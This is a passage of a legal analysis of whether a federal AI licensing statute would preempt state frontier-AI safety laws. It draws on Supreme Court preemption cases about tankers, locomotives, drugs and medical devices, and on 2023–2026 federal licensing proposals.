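| No tanker may exceed 125,000 tons | Preempted | The Coast Guard had dealt with size through a narrower rule |
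| Tankers of 50,000 tons or more must carry a state-licensed pilot | Preempted for ships in domestic trade only | Separate statutes reserve those ships' pilots to federal licensing |

White reasoned that Congress had made federal officials decide which tankers were safe enough for American waters, so a state could not turn away a certified tanker because it disagreed about the design. He refused to treat Title II's phrase "minimum standards" as decisive, though it suggests that states may exceed them. His reading weakens one of the arguments that later persuaded Judge Krause in the *Sikkelee* engine case. If Congress told an AI agency to write minimum safety standards, states could not assume that they were free to set stricter ones.

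A federal certificate did not exempt a ship from every state law. White accepted an earlier decision that let Detroit enforce a smoke ordinance against federally inspected ships, because the inspections were meant to ensure seaworthiness and the ordinance was meant to keep the air clean. But in the cases that upheld state laws, the federal license had never carried out a rule with the same aim as the state's. A federal license meant to prevent AI catastrophes would have the same aim as the laws in California, New York and Illinois, so the Detroit decision would not help those states much. It would help a state that limited air pollution from a developer's data center.

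### Tugs, size limits and federal inaction

The tug rule survived because White saw it as an operating rule suited to local waters. Title I authorized federal rules but did not require them, so he asked whether the Coast Guard had either required tugs in the Sound or decided that none were needed. It had done neither, though it had published a notice that it was considering a rule. White held that Washington's requirement could stand until a federal decision displaced it.

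Justice John Paul Stevens, joined by Justice Lewis Powell, objected that the tug rule penalized tankers for failing to meet invalid design standards, and that other states could add their own penalties, raising costs further. White replied that tugs for all of Atlantic Richfield's tankers in the Sound would cost about $277,500 a year, while a double bottom and twin propellers would add roughly $8.8 million to the price of one new 150,000-ton tanker, so nobody would redesign a ship to avoid the tugs. On this reasoning, a state that could not prescribe a model's safeguards might still require extra monitoring of models that lacked them, if the monitoring cost too little to force a redesign.

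The size ban was harder to decide. The Coast Guard let only one 70,000-ton vessel at a time through Rosario Strait, a narrow passage in the Sound, and lowered the limit to about 40,000 tons in bad weather. White took this as evidence that federal officials had considered tanker size and chosen a limited response, so he treated their failure to ban the largest tankers as a ruling that no ban was appropriate. He also relied on a clause in Title I that let states set higher safety standards "for structures only", which implied that they could not do so for ships.

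Justice Thurgood Marshall, joined by Justices William Brennan and Rehnquist, pointed out that the Rosario Strait rule was unwritten. Nothing in the record showed how it came about or whether the Coast Guard had considered size limits for the whole Sound. Marshall was right that the evidence was thin, and White's conclusion would look doubtful without the clause on structures.

The same dispute could arise whenever an AI agency regulated only part of a subject. If it required outside testing only for models with published weights, or exempted models below some size, a developer could argue that the agency had rejected testing for the rest. The agency could prevent much of this litigation by recording whether it had decided against a rule or had not considered one.

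### Crews, watches and a limited savings clause

In 1989 the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled more than 11 million gallons of oil. Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, and Washington State adopted new rules on tanker crews, equipment and reporting. A trade association whose members owned or operated more than 2,000 tankers sued. The Ninth Circuit upheld all but one of the challenged rules, but Justice Kennedy, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, rejected its reasoning in *United States v. Locke* (2000).

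The Ninth Circuit had started from the presumption against preemption. Kennedy pointed out that the sentence stating this presumption in the 1947 warehouse opinion begins with "So", because it follows from the sentence before it, which says Congress had legislated in a field the states had traditionally occupied. He concluded that the presumption does not apply where there has been "a history of significant federal presence". In shipping, that history began in 1789, when Congress passed its first law on federal certificates for ships. By 1871 it had also provided for licensing captains, chief mates, engineers and pilots.

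Frontier AI has no such history. Kennedy relied on two centuries of federal rules for ships themselves, which is more specific than the long federal role in defense or interstate commerce that an AI developer could point to. Almost any business could claim the exception if a general federal interest were enough. The exception might become relevant to AI after several decades of federal licensing, but it would be a weak argument in the first lawsuit.

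Washington also relied on savings clauses in the Oil Pollution Act, under which nothing in the Act affected state power to impose additional "requirements" relating to the discharge of oil. A rule meant to prevent spills seems to fit those words. Kennedy read them more narrowly, as preserving state rules on who pays for a spill but not on how to run a tanker. Congress had put the clauses in the title on liability and compensation, and had mostly limited them to "this Act", so they did not change the effect of the 1972 statute.

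An AI bill could have the same problem. If Congress put licensing in one title and lawsuits in another, a savings clause in the lawsuit title might protect injured people's claims but not Illinois's audit requirement. To protect state safety laws, drafters would need to make the clause cover the licensing title too.

Kennedy held that three of Washington's rules fell within the field occupied by Title II:

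- Tanker crews had to complete a training program approved by the state and carry out regular drills.
- Crew members had to be proficient in English.
- At least two licensed deck officers, a helmsman and a lookout had to be on watch throughout Washington's waters.

The training and language rules would have governed how an operator staffed a ship from the start of a voyage, perhaps thousands of miles away. The watch rule applied in all conditions, so Kennedy treated it as a general operating rule. He sent a separate rule for watches in poor visibility back to the lower courts, because Washington defended it as a response to conditions in the Sound.

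He also said that local rules are most likely to escape Title II if they have little effect outside the state, require no change to the ship's systems, impose no substantial burden, and are hard to break by accident. State AI laws do not fit this description well. A developer writes one safety framework for the whole company, and California has no local hazard, like a narrow strait for tankers, that makes a frontier model more dangerous there than in Ohio.

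### Casualty reports and AI incident reports

A fourth Washington rule is the closest match to an existing duty in the state AI laws. It required operators to report collisions, groundings, equipment failures, spills and near misses to the state, wherever in the world they happened. Each report had to include a brief analysis of any known causes and the steps taken to prevent a repeat.

Washington argued that its rule was similar to federal requirements. Kennedy answered that a similar state rule is still preempted if Congress wanted a single system. Congress had ordered the Coast Guard to specify which casualties operators must report and how, and he held that the resulting regulations were the "sole source" of a vessel's reporting duties on those matters. He stressed the burden of extra reports, the risk that an operator would break the state rule innocently, and the rule's effect on conduct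 outside the state.

Kennedy based this holding on a separate reporting statute and did not place the rule within Title II's field. The result still resembled a very small occupied field, because even a state duty identical to the federal one would have failed. An AI developer challenging state incident-reporting duties would therefore need to show only that Congress wanted one source of reporting rules, not that it had occupied the whole field of frontier safety.

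States defending their AI laws have some arguments that Washington State lacked in defending its tanker rules. International agreements and a long federal history supported uniform rules for shipping, and a ship's captain might visit many states without knowing their laws. Frontier developers, by contrast, are few, and the large ones can afford lawyers to track three deadlines. California and New York also let developers follow a designated federal reporting standard, which reduces the burden Kennedy worried about, though the duty would still exist under state law.

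The outcome would probably depend on the wording of the federal statute. If Congress ordered the agency to specify which AI incidents developers must report and how, *Locke* would give a developer a good argument against all three state duties. If Congress only allowed the agency to collect reports, a state could rely on the tug decision and keep its own rule until the agency acted.

### Locomotives and power that an agency has not used

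By the time of the tanker cases, federal officials had written many rules on tanker design. An older railroad case shows what can happen when the agency has written no rule on the subject.

The Boiler Inspection Act of 1911 at first covered only locomotive boilers, and the Supreme Court later held that it had left states free to regulate other equipment. In 1915 Congress extended the Act to the entire locomotive. Georgia then required automatic firebox doors, which protected firemen from heat and glare. Wisconsin required cab curtains in winter to keep snow from blowing in and soaking the crews' clothes. The Interstate Commerce Commission, which enforced the federal Act, had rules on whistles, headlights and many other things, but none requiring either device.

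Railroads challenged both laws. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Napier v. Atlantic Coast Line Railroad* (1926), Justice Louis Brandeis assumed that the state devices did not physically conflict with federal ones, but still held that federal law had occupied the field of locomotive equipment. Congress had given the Commission power over the design, construction and material of every part of a locomotive, including firebox doors and cab curtains. Brandeis wrote that the Commission's failure to use its full authority had "no bearing" on how to read the Act.

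Brandeis thus defined the field by *delegated* power, meaning everything Congress allowed the agency to regulate. When White upheld the tug rule, he looked at *exercised* power, meaning what the agency had actually regulated or deliberately left alone. Under Brandeis's approach, state laws are preempted once the federal statute takes effect, but under White's they are preempted one at a time as the agency makes decisions.

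The states argued that their laws protected workers' health, while federal law aimed to prevent accidents. Brandeis replied that both regulated the same equipment, so the difference in purpose did not matter. Nuclear law leaves states more room because a state's purpose can matter, and California could stop new reactors because of their cost. Brandeis suggested that anyone who wanted better protection should apply to the Commission, which could adopt different rules for different places and seasons.

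### Asbestos and the limits of precedent

The U.S. Supreme Court applied the 1926 decision again in *Kurns v. Railroad Friction Products Corp.* (2012). George Corson had spent 27 years in railroad repair shops, where he installed brake shoes and stripped insulation from boilers. He developed mesothelioma, a cancer, and sued companies connected with the equipment, arguing that its asbestos made the design defective and that they had failed to warn him.

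Justice Thomas, writing for six Justices, held that both claims were preempted because they concerned locomotive equipment, even though Corson was suing under ordinary tort law and manufacturers had not been subject to the federal Act's penalties during his employment. Thomas also rejected the federal government's argument that the Act did not reach hazards in repair shops, so an agency's narrow reading of its own powers may not limit the preempted field.

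Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Ginsburg and Breyer, agreed that federal law barred the design claim but would have allowed the claim about warnings, because a company can warn workers to wear masks without changing a brake shoe. Thomas thought the threat of liability would influence the design anyway. The same disagreement applies to state AI laws that require developers to publish safety information. A state could use Sotomayor's reasoning to argue that disclosure leaves the model unchanged, and a developer could cite Thomas in response if disclosure affects how it builds the model.

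### An AI agency with no standards

Suppose Congress gives a new agency power over the design, testing and release of frontier models, and the agency spends its first two years hiring staff. If a court followed *Napier*, the pathogen-test rule would be unenforceable from the start, even though no federal official had yet required a test. Under the tug decision, the state rule would stay in force until the agency required its own test or decided that none was necessary, even if it had already announced a consultation.

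The outcome is less clear if Congress orders the agency to issue standards and the agency misses the deadline. White's reasoning on tanker design relied heavily on a federal judgment that a particular ship was safe. If the agency has not made a safety judgment, a court may be reluctant to hold that a state has contradicted one.

The start date of the license requirement also matters. If developers needed a license to release a model from the first day, an agency with no standards might delay new models but would not leave them unregulated. If developers could keep releasing models without a license until the standards were ready, preempting state law immediately would create a gap in protection.

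A modern court would probably not extend the locomotive rule to a new AI statute. In *Kurns*, Justice Elena Kagan joined Thomas's opinion but called the 1926 decision "an anachronism". She wrote that Congress must now do much more to displace state law than give an agency authority over a subject, and cited a 1973 case in which the Court had refused to find preemption despite a detailed and comprehensive federal scheme. Sotomayor and the two Justices who joined her had similar doubts, so four of the nine Justices questioned the decision. Thomas emphasized that it was 85 years old and that nobody had asked the Court to overrule it, and did not defend its reasoning as a fresh reading of the statute.

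That respect for precedent protects the Court's reading of the locomotive statute but would not extend to a new AI act. A developer could reply that Congress knows how the Court read the locomotive statute, so copying its wording would suggest that Congress wanted the same result. That would be a fair argument if Congress copied the wording closely. A general grant of power to make AI safe would be much weaker evidence of that intent, especially after *Hencely*.

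Congress could settle the question in the text of the licensing act. In the Federal Railroad Safety Act of 1970, it let states regulate railroad safety until the Secretary of Transportation issued a rule or order "covering the subject matter" of the state requirement. Corson's side argued that this provision had narrowed the locomotive field, but Thomas held that the 1970 Act only supplemented older railroad laws. If Congress put a similar clause in the first AI licensing act, there would be no older licensing law to supplement, and the three states could keep enforcing their laws while the agency wrote its standards.

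## Drug approval: a federal license that did not occupy the field

No company may sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Like a reactor license, drug approval is a mandatory federal license based on safety, and the FDA writes detailed standards and enforces them. Yet the Supreme Court has let state and local governments impose their own safety duties on products the FDA regulates. Drugs are the main counterexample to the claim that federal licensing by itself displaces state safety law.

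### What the FDA approves

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 first required manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe. In 1962 Congress also required them to show that it worked, and barred sales until the FDA had expressly approved the drug.

A manufacturer starts with laboratory and animal tests, then asks the FDA to let it test the drug on people. Human trials usually have three phases. Researchers look for safe doses in a small group, then for early signs of benefit in a larger one, and finally compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment, often in thousands of patients. The manufacturer sends the FDA the results, details of how it makes the drug, and a proposed label. The label lists approved uses, doses and warnings, and the FDA reviews its wording as part of the application.

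The FDA continues to regulate a drug after approving it. Manufacturers must report serious and unexpected side effects to the agency within 15 days, and the agency can inspect factories and withdraw approval. Since 2007 it has also been able to require a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), a safety plan for a high-risk drug. For the most dangerous drugs, the plan can require special training for prescribers or limit where pharmacists dispense the drug.

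An AI agency built this way would require developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities. The agency would then review the results and the planned safeguards, and attach conditions to release. The first two field indicators, a broad license requirement and federal safety standards, would point toward federal law occupying the field. They point the same way for drugs, yet the states have kept much of their power.

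### Blood plasma in Hillsborough County

In 1980 Hillsborough County, Florida, adopted rules for centers that collect blood plasma. Centers had to test donors for hepatitis and give them a breath test for alcohol before each donation, and a donor could use only one center. The FDA already had standards for collecting plasma. A company that ran a center in the county sued, and a federal appeals court held that the FDA's regulations preempted all of the county's rules.

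The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *Hillsborough County v. Auto. Med. Labs* (1985). The FDA had stated in 1973 that it did not intend to displace state and local rules, and it did not withdraw the statement when it later expanded its regulations. But Justice Marshall, writing for the Court, held that the regulations would not have been exclusive even without that statement, because otherwise an agency would exclude the states from any subject it decided to regulate thoroughly. This reasoning is hard to reconcile with the Ninth Circuit's later decision on blood-clot warnings, which inferred that federal law occupied the field largely from the number of FAA regulations.

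The company also argued that stricter local rules would reduce the national supply of plasma, which federal policy was meant to protect. Marshall found this too speculative, because the company had no good evidence of a threat to the supply and the FDA had expressed no concern about one. A developer who claimed that state audits were holding back American AI would likewise need evidence for the claim.

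*Hillsborough* is more useful to state legislatures than most preemption cases about injured people, because the county was telling a business what tests to run before it could proceed, not awarding damages after an accident. The hypothetical pathogen-test rule would do much the same. The comparison is limited because plasma centers are local businesses and the FDA had described its standards as minimums. A frontier developer could argue that its industry is not local and that the standards in its license are not minimums.

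### A warning the FDA had already reviewed

Diana Levine lost part of an arm after staff at a Vermont clinic injected the nausea drug Phenergan directly into her vein. The drug can cause gangrene if it reaches an artery, and an intravenous drip is much safer. She sued the manufacturer, Wyeth, and a jury awarded her about $7 million because the label did not warn strongly enough against direct injection. The FDA had found the label's warnings sufficient when it approved the drug in 1955 and again when it approved later changes to the label.

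Wyeth argued that it could not have complied with both federal and state law, and that a jury should not overrule the FDA's judgment. It lost 6–3 at the U.S. Supreme Court in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). Justice Stevens, writing for the majority, pointed to an FDA rule that let manufacturers strengthen a warning before the agency had reviewed the change. The FDA could have rejected a stronger warning afterwards, but Wyeth had no clear evidence that it would have.

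On the second argument, Stevens noted that Congress had known for decades that patients sued drug companies under state law. It wrote a preemption clause for medical devices in 1976 but never wrote one for prescription drugs. Stevens took this as powerful evidence that FDA oversight was not meant to be "the exclusive means of ensuring drug safety and effectiveness". Federal approval set a floor, and the manufacturer remained responsible for its label at all times.

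Justice Alito, joined by Roberts and Justice Antonin Scalia, thought the FDA had considered the risks of direct injection and that a state jury should not be able to contradict the agency. Ellison and Martin (2009), two lawyers who analyzed the ruling that month, called it fact-specific and narrower than it could have been. A later decision, *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), supported their reading. The Court held that federal law preempted similar claims against makers of generic drugs, because those companies must copy the brand-name label and can't strengthen it on their own.

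If licensed AI developers could add safeguards first and tell the agency afterwards, they could rarely argue, as the engine maker Lycoming did, that needing federal permission kept them from obeying state law.

### When an agency claims the field for itself

The FDA had taken Wyeth's side. In the preamble to a 2006 labeling rule, it asserted that its approval of a label preempted contrary state law. A preamble explains a rule but lacks the force of law. When the FDA proposed the rule in 2000, it had said the rule would not preempt state law.

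The U.S. Supreme Court gave the preamble little weight because the FDA had reversed its longstanding view that state law complemented federal regulation without giving a reasoned explanation for the change. Crowell & Moring's *Wyeth v. Levine*, a law firm's note on the case, adds that the public had no chance to comment on the new position and that it conflicted with evidence of what Congress wanted. The majority would consider an agency's account of how state law affects a federal program, but it would not let the agency decide whether federal law preempted state law.

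In his concurrence in *Wyeth v. Levine*, Justice Breyer (2009) emphasized that the Court had not decided whether a specific regulation with the force of law could displace state law. An AI agency seeking to displace state safety laws would therefore do better to issue a binding rule after public comment than to announce its views in a preamble.

Even a binding rule would now face closer review. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference, under which judges had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges must now decide for themselves what the statute means, although they may still find the agency's reasoning persuasive. The decision wasn't about preemption, and the Court had already refused to defer on that question in *Wyeth*. Here it would mainly stop an AI agency from treating Congress's silence about the states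 as an ambiguity the agency may resolve in its own favor.

A rule declaring that only the federal government may regulate frontier-model safety would therefore probably fail, unless Congress had excluded the states or given the agency power to do so. A binding rule on a specific matter, such as who may see pathogen test results, would be more likely to succeed if the statute let the agency control that matter.

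An agency's statement that it does *not* want to exclude the states can carry more weight, as in *Hillsborough*, because a preemption claim based on the agency's own regulations is weak if the agency rejects it. But the agency could not return to the states a field that Congress had occupied. In the asbestos case, the Supreme Court rejected the federal government's narrow reading of the locomotive statute.

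### Mifepristone and a field defined by one safety program

A more recent case tested whether federal law could occupy a narrow field within drug regulation. It concerned mifepristone, a drug used in medication abortions. Under the drug's REMS, only specially certified providers and pharmacies may prescribe and dispense it. After the Supreme Court returned abortion law to the states in 2022, West Virginia banned abortion in most circumstances. GenBioPro, which makes generic mifepristone, argued that Congress had occupied the field of access to drugs under the strictest REMS controls.

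The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit ruled 2–1 against GenBioPro in *GenBioPro, Inc. v. Raynes* (2025). Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson reasoned that the state law was "upstream" of the federal one, because West Virginia regulated whether an abortion could happen, while the FDA regulated how providers dispensed the drug if one did. He also held that GenBioPro would lose even if both laws were in the same field, because Congress had not occupied it.

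Wilkinson called GenBioPro's definition of the field tautological because it only restated what the 2007 statute covered. He wrote that a court needs some "special feature", beyond pervasive regulation or a dominant federal interest, to find that Congress took over part of a traditional state subject such as health. That feature could be statutory text that naturally implies exclusivity, such as the emphasis on uniform standards in a federal tobacco inspection law, or a history of federal control, as in interstate navigation or nuclear safety. He found neither for drugs. Congress had provided in 1962 that the amendments it passed that year would displace a state drug law only if there was a "direct and positive conflict" between them.

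He also worried that GenBioPro's theory might stop states from limiting opioid prescriptions, since the FDA uses REMS for fentanyl products too.

Judge DeAndrea Gist Benjamin dissented on preemption. She argued that the field was narrow enough for federal law to occupy, since only 77 REMS were active in a market with more than 10,000 approved drugs. The 2007 Act also required the FDA to make its controls consistent across drugs with similar risks, which she compared to the tobacco law's uniform standards. She added that West Virginia was punishing doctors for prescribing a drug they were federally certified to prescribe. She would also have found conflict preemption, because the FDA had to avoid unduly burdening patients' access to the drug. Steven Boranian, writing on a blog for lawyers who defend drug companies, also thought the manufacturer had been "on solid footing".

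The dissent seems stronger on conflict preemption than on field preemption. An instruction to the FDA to keep its own controls consistent doesn't obviously bar states from regulating. Still, a frontier developer could use Benjamin's argument that the field is narrow, since a license would cover only a handful of the many thousands of models. Wilkinson would reply that a field's small size doesn't show that Congress occupied it, and that defining the field as "models covered by the licensing act" merely restates the act. His upstream argument would help California, New York and Illinois less, because their laws regulate how developers manage the same dangers that a license would address.

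*GenBioPro* appears to remain good law, though further review has not been ruled out. Its reach is disputed in *Bryant v. Moore*, a challenge to North Carolina's limits on mifepristone. The state allows medication abortion but had imposed restrictions that the FDA once required and later dropped. According to Carolina Journal's *4th Circuit could hear NC abortion drug case in October* (2026), Judge Catherine Eagles blocked several of those restrictions in 2024, including a rule that only physicians could provide the drug. She upheld requirements that the FDA had not considered and rejected, such as an in-person consultation beforehand. She also blocked a state requirement to report non-fatal complications to the FDA, but let the state require reports to its own health authorities.

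That last distinction would help states defend their AI incident reports, although the tanker decision would weigh against them if Congress orders one federal reporting system. The Fourth Circuit tentatively scheduled argument in *Bryant* for late October 2026, and the outcome is unconfirmed as of early December. The federal side is also unsettled. Mealey's *Va. Federal Judge Finds 2023 Mifepristone REMS Decision Arbitrary, Remands To FDA* (2026) reports that in July a judge sent the FDA's decision to drop in-person dispensing back to the agency.

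### Medical devices and the clause that changed the result

The FDA also approves high-risk medical devices before sale, but Congress treated state law differently for devices than for drugs. The 1976 device law bars state requirements on a device's safety or effectiveness that are "different from, or in addition to" federal ones.

*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) arose after a balloon catheter burst inside Charles Riegel's artery during heart treatment. He and his wife sued the manufacturer under New York law, claiming among other things that the catheter's design was defective. Scalia, writing for the Court, held that the FDA's approval of the catheter imposed federal requirements and that the lawsuit would impose different ones, so the statute preempted it. Plaintiffs could still sue a manufacturer for violating the federal requirements if state law imposed a matching duty.

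*Riegel* and *Wyeth* were decided a year apart, and both involved products that the same agency had approved before sale. The device manufacturer won because of an express preemption clause, while the drug manufacturer lost because the clause did not cover drugs. Scalia observed that Congress could have applied the clause to the whole Act. If Congress wanted an AI license to displace stricter state rules, it could borrow the device law's tested language instead of relying on a court to find that federal law occupied the field.

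The type of federal review also matters. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed state-law claims over a pacemaker part that the FDA had cleared only because it was substantially equivalent to an older product. The agency had not imposed specific safety requirements on that device. An AI agency that cleared new models only because they resembled earlier ones might leave states more room, even under an express preemption clause.

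### The 2026 proposals for an "FDA for AI"

The drug comparison became relevant to policy in 2026, after Anthropic announced its Mythos model and officials were alarmed by the model's ability to find security flaws. In May, Semafor's *White House reportedly weighs vetting AI models* (2026) cited a New York Times report that officials might review frontier models before release. Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* (2026) reported that some officials wanted early access to models without the power to block them, and that a White House official called talk of an executive order "speculation".

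*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) reports that senior officials considered a mandatory FDA-style license, but that the president's order created only a voluntary testing program led by the National Security Agency. On June 12 the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it. Bullock calls this a de facto licensing regime, built on powers that Congress had not designed for frontier AI.

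The administration then backed away from a formal license. *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (PYMNTS, July 5, 2026) reported that departing adviser Sriram Krishnan had ruled one out. Later that month, *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* (Eastland and Cook) described a plan for an industry-supported regulator under the Securities and Exchange Commission. In September, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the government still had not published the voluntary testing framework it had finalized in August.

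None of these steps created a licensing statute from which a court could infer that Congress had occupied the field. Even if Congress had adopted the plan for an industry-supported regulator, that plan might have made the inference harder, since Illinois kept its power over a Chicago grain exchange that wrote its own rules under federal supervision.

Judging by the drug cases, most of the three state laws would survive at first if Congress created an FDA-style license and wrote nothing about the states. A court would compare each state duty with what the agency had decided. Illinois's audit requirement would probably stand unless the agency had considered outside audits and rejected them. The pathogen-test rule would stand, like the county's hepatitis test, unless it obstructed a specific federal decision.

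That prediction is less certain than the drug cases alone suggest. States had regulated drugs long before the FDA existed, and the 1962 savings clause confirmed that they still could. A new AI act might lack such a clause, and a judge might think catastrophic risk called for a single regulator. But when Wilkinson explained why nuclear safety was different, he relied on the federal monopoly that had existed since nuclear power began rather than on the danger of reactors.

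## The Blumenthal–Hawley framework of 2023: a license with a role for state attorneys general

Congress has licensed reactors, aircraft and drugs, but it has only considered proposals to license frontier AI. Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, made an early and prominent one in September 2023. They wanted companies to hold a federal license for the most capable models and suggested that state attorneys general might help enforce the requirement. A court could read that suggestion as a sign that Congress did not want exclusive federal control, but states can help enforce a federal law without being free to write their own rules.

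### Altman asks for a license

Blumenthal and Hawley led the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. They held a hearing on May 16, 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The witnesses were Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor known for criticizing the AI industry. Blumenthal opened by playing an AI clone of his voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). Hawley wondered whether AI would be more like the printing press or the atom bomb.

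Altman suggested that the government combine licensing with testing for developing and releasing models above some threshold of capability, according to the U.S. Senate transcript. Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence* reports that, when questioned by Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana, he proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the license away. The law firm Pillsbury named four senators from both parties who supported a federal AI agency at the hearing. Senator Dick Durbin said he couldn't recall large companies ever pleading with Congress to regulate them.

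Among the witnesses, Montgomery asked for rules on particular uses of AI and opposed regulating the technology itself, while Marcus wanted a Cabinet-level organization. Marcus also argued for uniform rules because companies might have to train a separate expensive model for each state if Missouri and California regulated models differently. That cost would be serious if states dictated how a model must behave, but it has little bearing on the later laws in California, New York and Illinois, since a developer can publish a safety framework and report incidents in all three states without retraining a model.

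### What the two senators proposed

Blumenthal and Hawley announced their framework on September 8, 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). It was a short outline under five headings, listing what Congress "should" do. The text from the Office of Senator Blumenthal called for companies to register with an independent oversight body if they develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition.

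To get a license, a developer would have to give the oversight body information about its models and maintain four programs:

- risk management
- testing before deployment
- data governance, meaning control over how the company collects and uses data
- reporting of adverse incidents

The oversight body could audit companies that applied for licenses. It would also monitor technical developments and the economic effects of AI, and its staff would have to follow strict conflict-of-interest rules. Under the other headings, the senators proposed letting victims sue AI companies, limiting exports of advanced models and chips to adversaries, requiring disclosures to users, and protecting consumers and children.

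The outline did not specify what a company would need a license to do. At a hearing on September 12, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia asked whether the license would be for training a model, selling access to it, or using it in a product (transcript in Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2025). Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, answered that it should mostly be a license to deploy. He compared a new model to a new Boeing airplane, which the FAA certifies before United Airlines can fly it. Developers might also have to notify an authority when a training run began and ended.

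Smith's version would make the license resemble a type certificate, and courts still disagree about whether the field of aviation safety covers a certified design. The license would also not cover models that a company uses only internally. California, New York and Illinois require large developers to address the risks of internal use, so those parts of their laws might survive even if a court found that Congress had occupied the field of model deployment.

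### How the framework scores on the field indicators

Blumenthal and Hawley had circulated an outline for comment but had not written a statute for a court to interpret. Blumenthal told the September hearing that they had "no pride of authorship". The field indicators can therefore show only how a court might have interpreted an act that followed the outline closely.

Every company developing a covered model would have needed a license, whereas grain warehouses could choose whether to apply for a federal one. This requirement favors a finding that federal law occupies the field. But including facial recognition makes the field harder to define. Illinois has regulated companies' use of face scans since 2008, as a matter of privacy, and a judge would be reluctant to hold that a license for AI models displaced that law without mentioning it. The judge could avoid that result by defining the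 field more narrowly or by finding that federal law occupied no field.

The senators did not explain who would write the safety standards. They required a developer to have a testing program but not to have its models pass any particular test. If each company designed its own program, as it writes its own safety framework under the three state laws, the federal scheme would be more like the Chicago grain exchange's rules than the reactor standards.

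The federal interest varied by subject. The proposals on exports to China and Russia were the kind of foreign policy in which states have almost no role. Most of the rest concerned privacy, discrimination, fraud and children, which states have long regulated. A developer could argue that the export provisions showed a dominant federal interest in the whole subject, but after *Hencely* that argument would need support from the licensing provisions themselves.

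The states would have had the most trouble arguing that their laws fell outside the preempted field. SB 53 did not exist in 2023, but the license conditions covered risk management, testing and incident reports, much as the three state laws do now. California could not easily claim that its law had a function separate from the federal license, the kind of claim Kansas could make about its tax forms.

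The remaining indicator is what the text provides about the states, which it mentions directly only once. The oversight body was to cooperate with other enforcers, "including considering vesting concurrent enforcement authority in state Attorneys General". The word "considering" shows that the senators had not decided, but Blumenthal seemed to favor the idea. He told the September hearing that he and Hawley, both former state attorneys general, had a "deep and abiding affection" for those officials' enforcement powers.

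### Enforcing a federal law and making a state one

*Concurrent enforcement* means that federal and state officials can both sue over violations of the same federal law. Suppose the oversight body made the pathogen test a license condition and a developer skipped it. Concurrent enforcement would let the attorney general of Illinois sue the developer even if federal officials did nothing. But the attorney general could not demand a second test or set an earlier deadline, because the duty would be entirely federal.

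| | State enforces the federal license | State enforces its own law |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the duty | Congress or the federal agency | The state legislature |
| Can the state make it stricter? | No | Yes, unless federal law preempts the change |
| What if the agency drops the duty? | The state can no longer enforce it | The state duty remains |
| What if federal law occupies the field? | The state can still sue, because Congress authorized it | The state law is preempted |

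Congress has combined state enforcement with preemption before. Under the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, the federal law on junk email, state attorneys general can sue in federal court over many violations. The Act also displaces most state laws that specifically regulate commercial email, except where they prohibit falsehood or deception. Congress wanted more enforcers but a single set of rules, and it could do the same for AI. The three state laws would then be preempted, even though those states' attorneys general could enforce the federal law.

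If a federal statute lets states enforce it and has no other provision about the states, that is still some evidence that Congress did not mean to occupy the field. In Arizona v. United States, the Supreme Court rejected a state immigration provision that copied federal law, partly because the state could have brought charges that federal officials thought unwise. If Congress let fifty attorneys general sue under an AI licensing act, it would already have given up much of the federal government's control over enforcement, and a developer would find it harder to argue that Illinois's own law threatened a carefully managed federal enforcement policy.

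Giving state attorneys general the power to enforce a federal AI statute implies very little about whether states have lost the power to pass their own AI safety laws. A state generally needs permission from Congress to sue under a federal regulatory statute, whether or not it may also legislate on the same subject. A developer might argue otherwise from the Minnesota reactor case, where Judge Matthes inferred that states had no power over radiation hazards because Congress had provided that a state "shall have authority" once it signed an agreement. By analogy, Congress would not need to give attorneys general a role in AI safety if states already had one. But the nuclear agreements let states write and apply their own radiation rules, which they would not have needed permission to do if their ordinary powers had survived.

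The provisions on private lawsuits also leave unclear whether state law would survive. The framework called for "private rights of action" against AI companies whose models breach privacy, violate civil rights or cause other harm recognized by law. A new federal claim would not necessarily preserve any state law. But the senators seemed to expect existing law to continue, because they wanted Congress to act where "existing laws are insufficient". They also wanted to clarify that AI is not covered by Section 230, a 1996 provision that protects online services from liability, including under state law, for content that others supply. Removing that protection would make state lawsuits easier, which suggests that the senators did not mean to exclude the states.

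Lawsuits by injured people can survive even when federal law occupies a field. In *Silkwood*, the Supreme Court allowed damages for a plutonium leak although federal law occupied the field of nuclear safety. Evidence that Congress wanted victims to sue AI companies would therefore do little to show that it also wanted to preserve Illinois's yearly audit requirement, which applies before anyone is hurt.

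### Three missing provisions

An actual bill would have needed to settle at least three matters that the outline left open, and each would affect preemption.

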